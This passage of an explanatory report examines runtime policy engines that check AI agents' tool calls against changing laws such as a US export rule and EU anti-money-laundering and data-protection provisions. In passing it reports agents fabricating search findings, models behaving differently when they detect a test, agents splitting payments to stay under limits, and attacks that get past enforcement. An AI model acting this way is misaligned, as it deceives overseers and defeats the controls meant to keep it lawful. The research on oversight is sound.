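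ArentFox Schiff's *Was It a Bird?* (2025) reports that the Treasury Secretary announced the suspension of the Affiliates Rule in a television interview on 30 October, and that the White House followed with a one-sentence fact sheet on 1 November. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) confirms that the rule stayed in effect through 9 November. A company that switched off its machine rule after the interview would have allowed forbidden exports for up to eleven days. Waiting for the legal text left little time to update the machine rule, because the text was released for public inspection at 8:45 a.m. on 10 November, the day the suspension took effect.

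The notice of suspension, published in the Federal Register (2025), also scheduled the rule's return. Twelve of its instructions for amending the regulations begin "Effective November 10, 2026, amend". A careful company could therefore have coded the return a year in advance, but would then have had to cancel it in the final days. On 23 September 2026, the Treasury Secretary announced that the trade truce with China that had led to the suspension would last two months longer. But BIS had not yet changed the date of the rule's return, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026). BIS issued the extension on 5 November, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), and published it on 9 November, one day before the rule was due back, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve,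 Not a Repeal* (2026).

In December 2026, the rule does not bind exporters, but BIS has not repealed it. Both law firms say the suspension runs through 10 January 2027, which would bring the rule back on 11 January unless BIS acts again. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) says the rule takes effect on 10 January. The first suspension ended on 9 November and the rule was due to return the next day, so 11 January is more likely, but a company can avoid the question by holding the affected exports on both 10 and 11 January. Summaries also contain clearer mistakes. For example, Crowell & Moring date the rule's publication to 20 September 2025, ten days too early.

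An announced change should therefore go into the system as "pending" and not affect verdicts until a lawyer has seen the legal text. In the meantime, the company can collect the ownership data it will need. As with OFAC's rule, it needs this data because the US government's screening list will not name the affiliates, according to The National Law Review.

### Storing two dates for each rule

A company that has to explain one of the engine's old verdicts needs to know what the law was on that day and which version of the rule the engine applied. It can store both by recording, for each version of a rule, when that version is legally binding and when the engine used it. Database designers call this bitemporal storage. Staff never overwrite a version. When they learn that one was wrong, they record when the engine stopped using it and add a corrected version.

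Here is such a table for the affiliates rule. The legal dates are the real ones, with 11 January taken as the date of return, and the dates on which this exporter's engine learned of each change are invented. Every period ends just before its closing date:

| Version | Binds from | Binds until | Engine learned | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29 September 2025 | Open | 2 October 2025 | 14 November 2025 |
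| B | 29 September 2025 | 10 November 2025 | 14 November 2025 | Open |
| C | 10 November 2026 | Open | 14 November 2025 | 9 November 2026 |
| D | 11 January 2027 | Open | 9 November 2026 | Open |

Suppose that on 12 November 2025 the exporter's agent proposed to ship machine parts to a company that a listed party owned 60% of. There was no licence, and the engine denied the shipment. A year later, the customer claims damages for the delay, and an auditor runs this query, in which a far-future date stands for "open":

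```
SELECT version FROM rule_versions
WHERE rule = 'affiliates'
  AND binds_from <= :act   AND :act   < binds_until
  AND learned    <= :known AND :known < replaced;
```

The auditor first sets both dates to 12 November 2025, and only version A matches. On that day the engine's record of the ban had no end date, so the engine worked as designed when it denied the shipment.

The auditor then leaves the date of the act unchanged and sets the date of knowledge to 10 December 2026. Version A no longer counts because staff have replaced it. Version B ended on 10 November 2025, two days before the shipment. Version C was cancelled, and version D had not begun by the shipment date. No version matches, so the affiliates rule did not forbid the shipment. The denial was a false block, caused by the four days the exporter took to act on the suspension.

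For a shipment on 30 September 2025, the two searches give the opposite result. The search limited to information available that day finds no matching version, so the engine allowed the shipment, but the search using today's information finds version B. The engine therefore missed a violation, which the exporter may want to report to BIS before BIS finds it.

If the staff had corrected the dates directly in version A, the table would show that no ban applied on 12 November 2025, and the denial would look like a malfunction. A log entry with the rule's version number would help explain the denial only if the company had kept the old version.

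The second period is especially useful when a court interprets a statute, because the court's reading generally applies to earlier events as well. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats its interpretation as the meaning a provision has had from the start, unless it limits the effect of the ruling. If the court decided in 2028 what "untargeted" scraping means, staff would add a version that binds from February 2025, when the ban began to apply, and record that it entered the engine in 2028. The engine's past verdicts might then be wrong even though nobody had delayed an update. The table would at least show which reading the company had used before the ruling, and a note from its lawyer could explain why.

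### Tasks that run across a change

The law can change while an agent is working on a task that takes several days. Whether an act is forbidden generally depends on the law in force on the day of the act, so the policy engine should check each tool call against the current rules. If it loads the rules only at the start of the task, it will miss a ban that takes effect partway through.

Suppose an agent accepts an export order on 8 January 2027, takes payment and books a ship for 12 January. None of these steps breaches the affiliates rule, but if the rule returns on 11 January, the shipment will need a licence. An engine that checks only the current date would deny the final call to ship the goods, after the exporter had promised delivery. A better engine would also check the planned shipping date when the agent accepts the order. It should then warn a person rather than deny the order, since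 BIS may extend the suspension again.

Time can also pass between the engine's verdict and the action's effect. If an employee takes until the next morning to approve a held payment, the engine should test it again before releasing it. The engine should also retest a payment that the agent schedules for a later date. The company should hold that payment in its own system until then, because the engine can't recall an order from the bank if the payee is added to a sanctions list overnight. Each recorded approval should name the version of the rule that the reviewer relied on, so that staff can find and reconsider the affected approvals when the rule changes.

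### Getting a new rule to every engine

A large company may run hundreds of copies of its policy engine, and each has to receive the new rule. Open Policy Agent (OPA) uses bundles, which are archives of rules and data that each copy downloads from a central server. By default, a copy checks for a new bundle every one to two minutes and downloads it only if it has changed. It then switches to the new bundle in a single step, so no verdict mixes old and new rules. Staff can give each bundle a revision number, which OPA includes in its decision logs.

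After a rule changes, different copies of the policy engine may apply different rules for a minute or two. The company can avoid this by coding a new ban in advance, so that every copy has the rule and its start date weeks before the ban takes effect. The start date should include a time zone, because when 2 December began in Brussels, it was 1:00 in Helsinki.

A longer delay can arise if a copy loses contact with the server. OPA then goes on using the last bundle it activated, which keeps the agents working but may leave them under old law for days. The rules themselves can test for this. In the following rule, issued_ns is the time at which the company built the bundle, and the large number is 24 hours in nanoseconds:

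```
default fresh := false

fresh if time.now_ns() - data.release.issued_ns < 86400000000000
```

If "fresh" is false, the other rules can return "undecided" for any action that a recent listing might affect. Under this design, the company has to issue a new bundle every day even when no rule has changed, or all its engines will stop at once.

Stored verdicts are an easily overlooked cause of delay. To save time, a gateway may store for an hour the verdict that a payee is not on the sanctions list, and keep paying that payee after the engine has received a new list that includes them. The gateway should discard stored verdicts whenever the policy bundle changes. Staff can also bring back an old sanctions list by accident if a new bundle contains a programming error and they replace it with last month's, unless they distribute the list separately.

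Joshi and colleagues' AgenticRei identifies the rule version behind each decision by storing a hash of the loaded policy files. It also records the rule that matched and the issuers of any credentials. An auditor can hash an archived policy and check that it is the one the engine used, but nobody can reconstruct the policy from the hash, so the company must keep every version. The record contains the names of the attributes in a request but not their values, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that reproducing a decision in full would require logging the request data as well. An auditor also cannot tell from the hash whether the policy matched the law on the day of the decision, so the company needs the date from which each version binds.

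### Machine-readable law

Much of the engine's delay would disappear if authorities published their laws in a form that software could apply directly. Some of the tools needed for this already exist. LegalRuleML, a standard from the OASIS consortium, lets an author mark up a rule with its exceptions and the period in which it applies. Catala, a programming language developed in France, places each piece of code beside the sentence of the statute it implements, so a lawyer and a programmer can check the two together.

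*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in which an independent registry would record each AI system as a legal object tied to an identified person or company. The system would carry "smart legal instruments", which software evaluates each time the agent acts. An instrument can contain a legal context clause, which brings in the legislation, regulations and court decisions that apply to the act, as they stand at that time.

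That is the right date to choose. On 31 October 2025, the clause would have referred to the affiliates rule, which still bound exporters despite the television interview. On 12 November, it would have referred to the suspension. However, the software can check an action against the law in force only if somebody has already coded that law. The delay is about as long as before if each company does this itself, but if the authority publishes tested code with the legal text, companies can skip most of the reading and coding, and a week's delay might shrink to a few hours.

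Blycha and colleagues argue that once autonomous machines take part in the legal and economic system, it cannot work without infrastructure of this kind. This is a very strong claim, given that they list the design's empirical validation, formal specification and basis in legislation as open questions.

Official code would also need a legal status. The Federal Register already offers its documents in XML, a format that programs can read, but this edition is unofficial and gives no legal notice to the public or the courts. Anyone doing legal research is supposed to check the official PDF. If authorities published code on the same terms, a company that followed it could still break the law wherever the code differed from the text of the law. An authority could instead promise not to penalise anyone who relied on its code. That promise would be fairly safe for a sanctions list or an ownership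 threshold, but for a ban on manipulation, the authority's programmers would first have to settle questions the legislature left open.

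## Enforcing a prohibition and disclosing what it says

Enforcing a ban and disclosing what it says are separate decisions. A policy engine can enforce a sanctions ban on an agent that has no information about the ban, and a company can copy the whole ban into the agent's instructions without enforcing it. The company also has to decide what to tell the agent, its user, the person affected, the regulator and the public, because each may need different information.

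### Four combinations

The law is public in each case below, but the cases differ in whether an engine checks for a breach and in who learns what the company's own rule tests for.

| Combination and example | Agent | User | Person affected | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced and disclosed: an embargo on payments to country XX | Has the rule in its instructions | Reads the reason for a denial | The supplier can learn why no money has come | Can inspect the rule and the log | Can read the embargo |
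| Enforced but not disclosed: a bank's test for suspicious transfers | Gets a bare denial | The customer learns only that the transfer is on hold | Often the same customer | Receives the bank's report | Can read the law but not the bank's test |
| Disclosed but not enforced: the ban on manipulation, written into a prompt | Has the rule in its instructions | May read the company's policy | Usually learns nothing | Hears of breaches through complaints | Can read the AI Act |
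| Neither: a new ban that the company has overlooked | Nothing | Nothing | May know the ban better than the company does | Knows the ban but not the company's gap | Can read the ban |

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on the third combination in *LEANGUARD*. Their engine checks tool calls against rules written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. They tested it on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company, in which every agent receives the company's policy in ordinary language. Without the engine, five models made at least 33 calls that the coded rules forbid, in 28 of roughly 1,400 runs, and with it they made none. The low rate without the engine doesn't show how much the written policy helped, because no agent ran without that policy.

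Some users know the rules because they wrote them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants set rules that allowed an action, blocked it or required the assistant to ask first. After each of 18 scripted actions, the assistant reported whether it had completed or skipped the action. An employee who uses a company's agent rarely helps write the rules, so a denial may be the first sign that a rule exists.

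### Three replies to a blocked agent

Suppose an agent proposes to pay 18,400 euros to a supplier on the sanctions list, and no licence covers the payment. The engine can explain its denial in more or less detail:

| Reply | What the agent can replan | What repeated denials reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Bare denial: "Denied" | Very little; it can guess at a change, retry or stop | The outline of the rule, slowly |
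| Reason code: "Sanctions" | It can rule out irrelevant changes, such as a later payment date, and refer the case to compliance staff | Which payments fall under which rule |
| Full rule: "Payee listed; no licence covers this amount" | It can look for a licence or another supplier | Facts in the company's records, such as which suppliers it has matched to the list |

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, compared similar replies. In their system, a language model describes each proposed call by choosing from fixed labels, such as whether its arguments match the user's request, and fixed rules turn the labels into a verdict. They reran 70 test cases under each of three conditions and measured what happened after the first denial:

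| Reply | Agent still completed the task | Engine denied at least two calls |
|---|---|---|
| Structured explanation | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| "Tool call denied" | 32.5% | 70.0% |
| No message | 34.9% | 76.7% |

The explanation helped, but the test used one model and few cases, so the small difference in completed tasks between the last two rows means little.

In a larger comparison by Sankar and colleagues, agents received either a bare denial or the broken rule with a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation. The rule and hint cut blocked calls from 983 to 719. Agents given them later met the missing requirement and carried out 9.1% of the denied actions, compared with 5.5% after a bare denial. Task completion rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance. Explanations therefore saved agents many pointless retries but helped them complete few additional tasks. In Zheng and colleagues'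 test of ActPlane, agents complied after nearly every explained denial. The gap probably arises largely because the studies measured different things. An agent can comply by giving up a forbidden act, while Sankar and colleagues counted only acts that the agent went on to complete lawfully.

The wording of a refusal also affects whether an agent stops, but a company can't rely on the reply alone to stop it. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested agents whose search tool refused to help with unanswerable questions. Two of the models declined to answer 79.5% of the time after a bare refusal, 83.7% after an explanation and 92.5% after a direct instruction. Another agent, Search-R1, almost never declined and searched more after a refusal. In 72% of its wrong runs, it reported a finding in its reasoning that no search had returned.

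### Choosing what to reveal

A true explanation of a denial can still be useless to the agent that receives it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines denials that have several reasons, each sufficient alone. It scores whether the stated reason is true and, separately, whether changing the stated facts would get the request allowed. Suppose a payment exceeds the company's 50,000-euro limit and goes to a supplier on a sanctions list. If the agent is told only about the limit, it may get the treasurer's approval and then be denied again because of the sanctions ban.

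Researchers in access control worked on this problem long before AI agents. Kapadia, Sampemane and Campbell (2004), in *KNOW Why Your Access Was Denied*, propose a system with a second policy, which they call a meta-policy, that determines which parts of the first policy a user may learn. Their system gives each possible change to a request a cost and looks for the cheapest way to gain access that it may reveal. In simplified form, it chooses a set of changes S that

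minimises Σ cost(s) over the changes s in S,

provided that the policy would allow the changed request and the user may learn of every change in S.

The designer must set the costs carefully when the rule is a legal prohibition. Suppose an agent has to settle a 60,000-euro invoice from an unscreened supplier. Screening costs 1, the treasurer's approval costs 3, and lowering the amount below 50,000 euros costs 1. The advice with the lowest total cost, 2, is then to screen the supplier and lower the amount. Because the agent still has to settle the whole invoice, it may take this as advice to pay in two parts. The designer has to exclude changes that could lead to such splitting, however low their cost.

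Sankar and colleagues face the same difficulty with a program that searches for a permitted version of a blocked call. The designer specifies which edits preserve the user's intent, and Lean proves that the rules allow the edited call. In recorded runs, the program found such an edit for 88 of the 252 denials caused by a wrong argument, usually in about two milliseconds. Most of these edits were harmless, such as sending a refund to the original payment method. Agents didn't receive the edits during the runs, so the test doesn't show whether the edits would have helped.

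Every reply also reveals something about the rule. Even bare verdicts on a series of similar calls reveal which differences matter, and detailed replies reveal them sooner. In *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), models improved rejected plans without having asked good questions beforehand, because the rejections contained the missing information. One model asked fewer than one question per task on average, yet its loss, which measures how far its plans fell short, dropped from 0.98 to 0.62 after rejections.

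Disclosure matters little for a sanctions list that anyone can download, but a great deal for a bank's test for suspicious transfers, which works better if launderers don't know it. A company can limit the number of denials per task and then refer the matter to a person. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) expect the agents that retry hardest to be those that meet an action the platform can't govern. They therefore keep one record per type of unknown action, not one per attempt, so that an agent stuck in a loop can't fill the table.

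### When the law forbids an explanation

Money-laundering law sometimes makes the explanation itself illegal. Under Article 39 of Directive (EU) 2015/849, banks and their staff may not tell the customer or third parties that they are sending, will send or have sent information to the financial intelligence unit, the authority that receives reports of suspicious transactions. They also may not reveal that a money-laundering analysis is under way or may follow. Lawyers call such a disclosure tipping off. From 10 July 2027, Article 73 of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624 will impose a similar ban directly on banks throughout the EU. American law also forbids a bank to tell anyone involved in a transaction that it has reported it.

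These provisions cover the report and the analysis. They don't stop a bank from telling a customer that a transfer hasn't gone through, but it must not mention its suspicion.

This limits what the engine can tell the agent. If a customer-service agent receives the reply "possible money laundering", that phrase becomes part of the text it uses to write its next message to the customer. Telling the agent to keep the reason secret may not work, since agents don't always follow their prompts. The engine should therefore send the reason to the bank's anti-money-laundering officer and only a neutral reply to the agent. The bank should use the same neutral reply for ordinary holds, such as those for missing documents, because customers may learn what it means if it is used only for suspicious transfers.

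*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a related design for agents with long-term memory. Software checks the agent's statements about itself and its user before they are released. If the software has to withhold a fact, it can return a status message that doesn't reveal the protected details. For a suspicious transfer, even the status "withheld" could reveal the suspicion if innocent customers never received it.

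A denial can also warn the customer. Article 35 of the directive generally requires a bank to hold a suspicious transaction until it has filed its report and followed any instructions from the authority. If holding the transaction is impossible or would probably frustrate efforts to pursue those who benefit from it, the bank carries it out and reports immediately afterwards. A rule that always denies suspicious transfers would not allow for this exception, so having the engine return "undecided" and letting the officer choose would be better.

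### When the law requires an explanation

Data protection law can require some disclosure. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. When a company makes such decisions, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person concerned to meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

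The Court of Justice of the European Union explained this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a judgment of February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract for ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used personal data to reach the result. Providing only a mathematical formula wouldn't be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the outcome might be. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the customer's interests against the company's.

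A company therefore can't satisfy a customer's request by sending them a Rego rule, and a reason code will usually give too little information. If its engine refuses someone a loan without human involvement, the company needs a sentence such as "We refused because you have lived at your address for less than a year; after a year, we would have approved the loan." The second half has to be true, and it would mislead the applicant if their income was also too low, which is again the problem of several sufficient reasons. Harbour Parts Ltd could not demand such an explanation for a blocked payment, because the GDPR protects individuals, not companies.

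Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions in which a human takes part. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

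Suppose an agent ranks job applicants and a recruiter rejects those at the bottom. A rejected applicant could ask what part the ranking played. If the engine had stopped the agent from forwarding an application because it did not include a work permit, the company would probably have to mention that too. Lawyers may dispute when the right to an explanation begins, because Article 86 is in a different chapter from the high-risk duties that the Omnibus postponed. The right will probably have little practical effect before those duties apply to recruitment in December 2027.

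The law provides for conflicts between secrecy and explanation. Article 41 of the money-laundering directive requires member states to restrict people's access to their data, as far as necessary and proportionate, so that banks can keep their reports secret. Article 86 does not apply where other EU law, or national law that complies with it, makes an exception. A bank answering a customer's request can therefore leave out the suspicion. To do this reliably, it has to record who may learn each reason.

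### Public laws and secret tests

Lon Fuller, who challenged Hart with the military truck, explained in *The Morality of Law* (1964) why law should be public. He tells of a king named Rex who angers his subjects by writing a legal code and keeping it secret. Fuller grants that few people ever read the laws, but he considers publication worthwhile because some do and others follow their example. People can also criticise a published law and check whether officials obey it.

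That last reason applies to policy engines. The statute may be public, but the machine rule determines which requests are blocked. If a company's rule defines "untargeted" scraping as collecting more than 1,000 images, a researcher whose lawful request for 1,200 is blocked can't challenge the limit without knowing what it is. Fuller also demanded that officials follow the law as announced. A machine rule that blocks more than the statute forbids doesn't meet that demand when the company presents it as the law.

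Meir Dan-Cohen's *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984) gives a reason for keeping some rules from the public. Conduct rules tell people how to behave, and decision rules tell officials how to judge what people have done. Dan-Cohen imagines the public and the officials in two soundproof rooms, each hearing only its own rules. Judges could then excuse people who committed crimes under threat, a defence called duress, without the public knowing that the defence existed. Nobody would give in to a threat too easily because they expected to be excused. Real legal systems can't separate the two audiences completely, and Dan-Cohen recognises that trying to do so may conflict with the ideal of the rule of law.

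The ban on money laundering is a conduct rule, and a bank's test for which transfers to examine resembles a decision rule. Keeping the test secret is easier to defend, because an honest customer can obey the law without knowing the test. Dan-Cohen's judges excuse people who broke a rule they knew about, but a secret machine rule that blocks lawful transfers burdens customers who had no chance to comply with it. A bank can keep the test secret and still owe those customers a prompt review.

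None of this entitles the agent to know the rules. Fuller was concerned with fairness to people, and a company that withholds the rules from a program isn't obviously wronging anyone. Whether the company should tell the agent depends on what the agent can do with the information.

### Law-Following AI

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) give the agent's own knowledge of the law a central role. They argue that in high-stakes settings, above all in government, the law should require developers to design agents that refuse illegal acts. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. The law would directly impose a broad set of duties on the agent, such as those at the core of constitutional and criminal law.

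The agent must know the law to do this. O'Keefe and colleagues criticise earlier proposals to code a small, fixed set of rules in advance, which is roughly what a policy engine does. They argue that language models can already read laws written in ordinary language with some reliability. Future agents could find the laws that apply, follow changes to them and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

Their main reason is that punishment after the fact restrains governments poorly. Immunity often protects officials and the state, and an AI agent does not fear prison. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises the case for using law instead of moral values chosen by developers: law is made by democratic legislatures, comes from a limited set of recognised sources, is usually more precise, and has established ways to settle disputes about its meaning. The workshop's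 participants disagreed about whether liability could restrain private companies well enough, but few disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than human officials.

A policy engine can be built to work without the agent's cooperation. Palumbo and colleagues treat the agent as an untrusted component that may attempt anything, and their system, FORGE, doesn't require the model to recognise an attack or reason about the rules. Even an agent that has been deceived or doesn't know the rules can't make a forbidden call, provided that the call goes through the enforcement point and the engine has the right facts.

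Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, gives a reason to prefer that assumption. She considers the legal side of the proposal workable but doubts that developers can make an agent obey the law reliably. She cites experiments in which models behaved well when they recognised a test but differently otherwise, and warns of "performative compliance". An agent might also follow the letter of a law while defeating its purpose, for example by splitting a payment to stay under a limit. Her remedies include monitoring and restrictions after deployment, and a policy engine could provide some of both.

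But an engine can't do everything that O'Keefe and colleagues want from the agent, because it checks only what reaches the enforcement point. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, attacks whose harm was in the text of the agent's reply still succeeded in 30.2% of the customer-service and travel runs with the engine, compared with 41.0% without it. An agent that knew the law and was disposed to obey it might have refused to write the text. It could also avoid starting a task that was bound to end in a forbidden step, such as an export order due to ship after a ban begins.

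The approaches also differ in whom they restrain. O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about an official who wants the agent to break the law. If the official's own ministry runs the engine, the official can have the rule deleted. An agent that refuses by design is harder to misuse, but the ministry could replace it with one that obeys, so the proposal relies on a legal requirement. A company that wants to comply can use both approaches. It can give the agent the published law so that the agent plans better, and use the engine to catch the calls that still break the law. A test that works only while it is secret should stay in the engine.

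### What the engine itself has to see

A check also discloses information from the agent to the engine. To decide whether an agent may email an outsider, the engine needs some information about the recipient. If the whole email goes to the engine and then into a tamper-evident log, personal data may stay there for years. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that default denial doesn't protect against this, because it doesn't limit how much of each action the engine receives.

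Their companion paper, *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026), gives a remedy. It sorts the fields of each tool call into three tiers:

| Tier | What the engine receives | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The value itself | The number of attachments |
| Derived | A less revealing value that software computes from it | The domain of an email address; whether the payee is on the company's list of known payees |
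| Payload | Nothing | The subject of an email; the memo on a payment |

In Oswal and Cadeddu's reference set of 19 fields, 11 pass unchanged, 6 pass only in derived form and 2 never leave the agent's environment. An unclassified field counts as payload, so forgetting to classify one makes a rule fail to match but doesn't leak the data. Software on the agent's side hashes all the original values before removing any, so the log still refers to the full call. An auditor who later obtains the original email can hash it and confirm that it matches the log.

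The classification itself needs protection. If an administrator moves the subject line from payload to policy, every later email discloses its subject to the engine, and no denial occurs to reveal the change. Oswal and Cadeddu address this with a limit set in the agent's environment, which is off by default. The limit can reduce what the engine receives but never increase it.

Derived values can also reveal more than the designer intended. An early version was meant to remove identifiers from file paths but passed "patient-record-778812" unchanged, because it recognised numbers only when they stood alone. The developers then dropped the last part of every path, so rules could no longer depend on a file's name. Even a correct derived value can be sensitive. The name of an outside service alone may show that a task concerns somebody's medical treatment.

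The design also requires the engine to trust values derived on the agent's side, because it never receives the data needed to check them. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge this and suggest that a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, could one day solve the problem. The system runs only in a few private pilots. The 19 fields come from its developers' own set of rules, so other companies may need to divide their fields differently.

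Sanctions rules are one likely case. A yes-or-no value is enough to check whether a payee is on the company's own list, but checking the payee's owners requires its name. Either the engine receives the name, or a screening program in the agent's environment checks the owners and the engine relies on the result. A language-model judge needs still more information. Google's earnings policy depends on the body of an email, although Oswal and Cadeddu report never having seen such a rule. A company that wants a judge to check the body has to send the engine the full text, but it can limit the exposure by running the judge on its own systems and keeping the text out of the permanent log.
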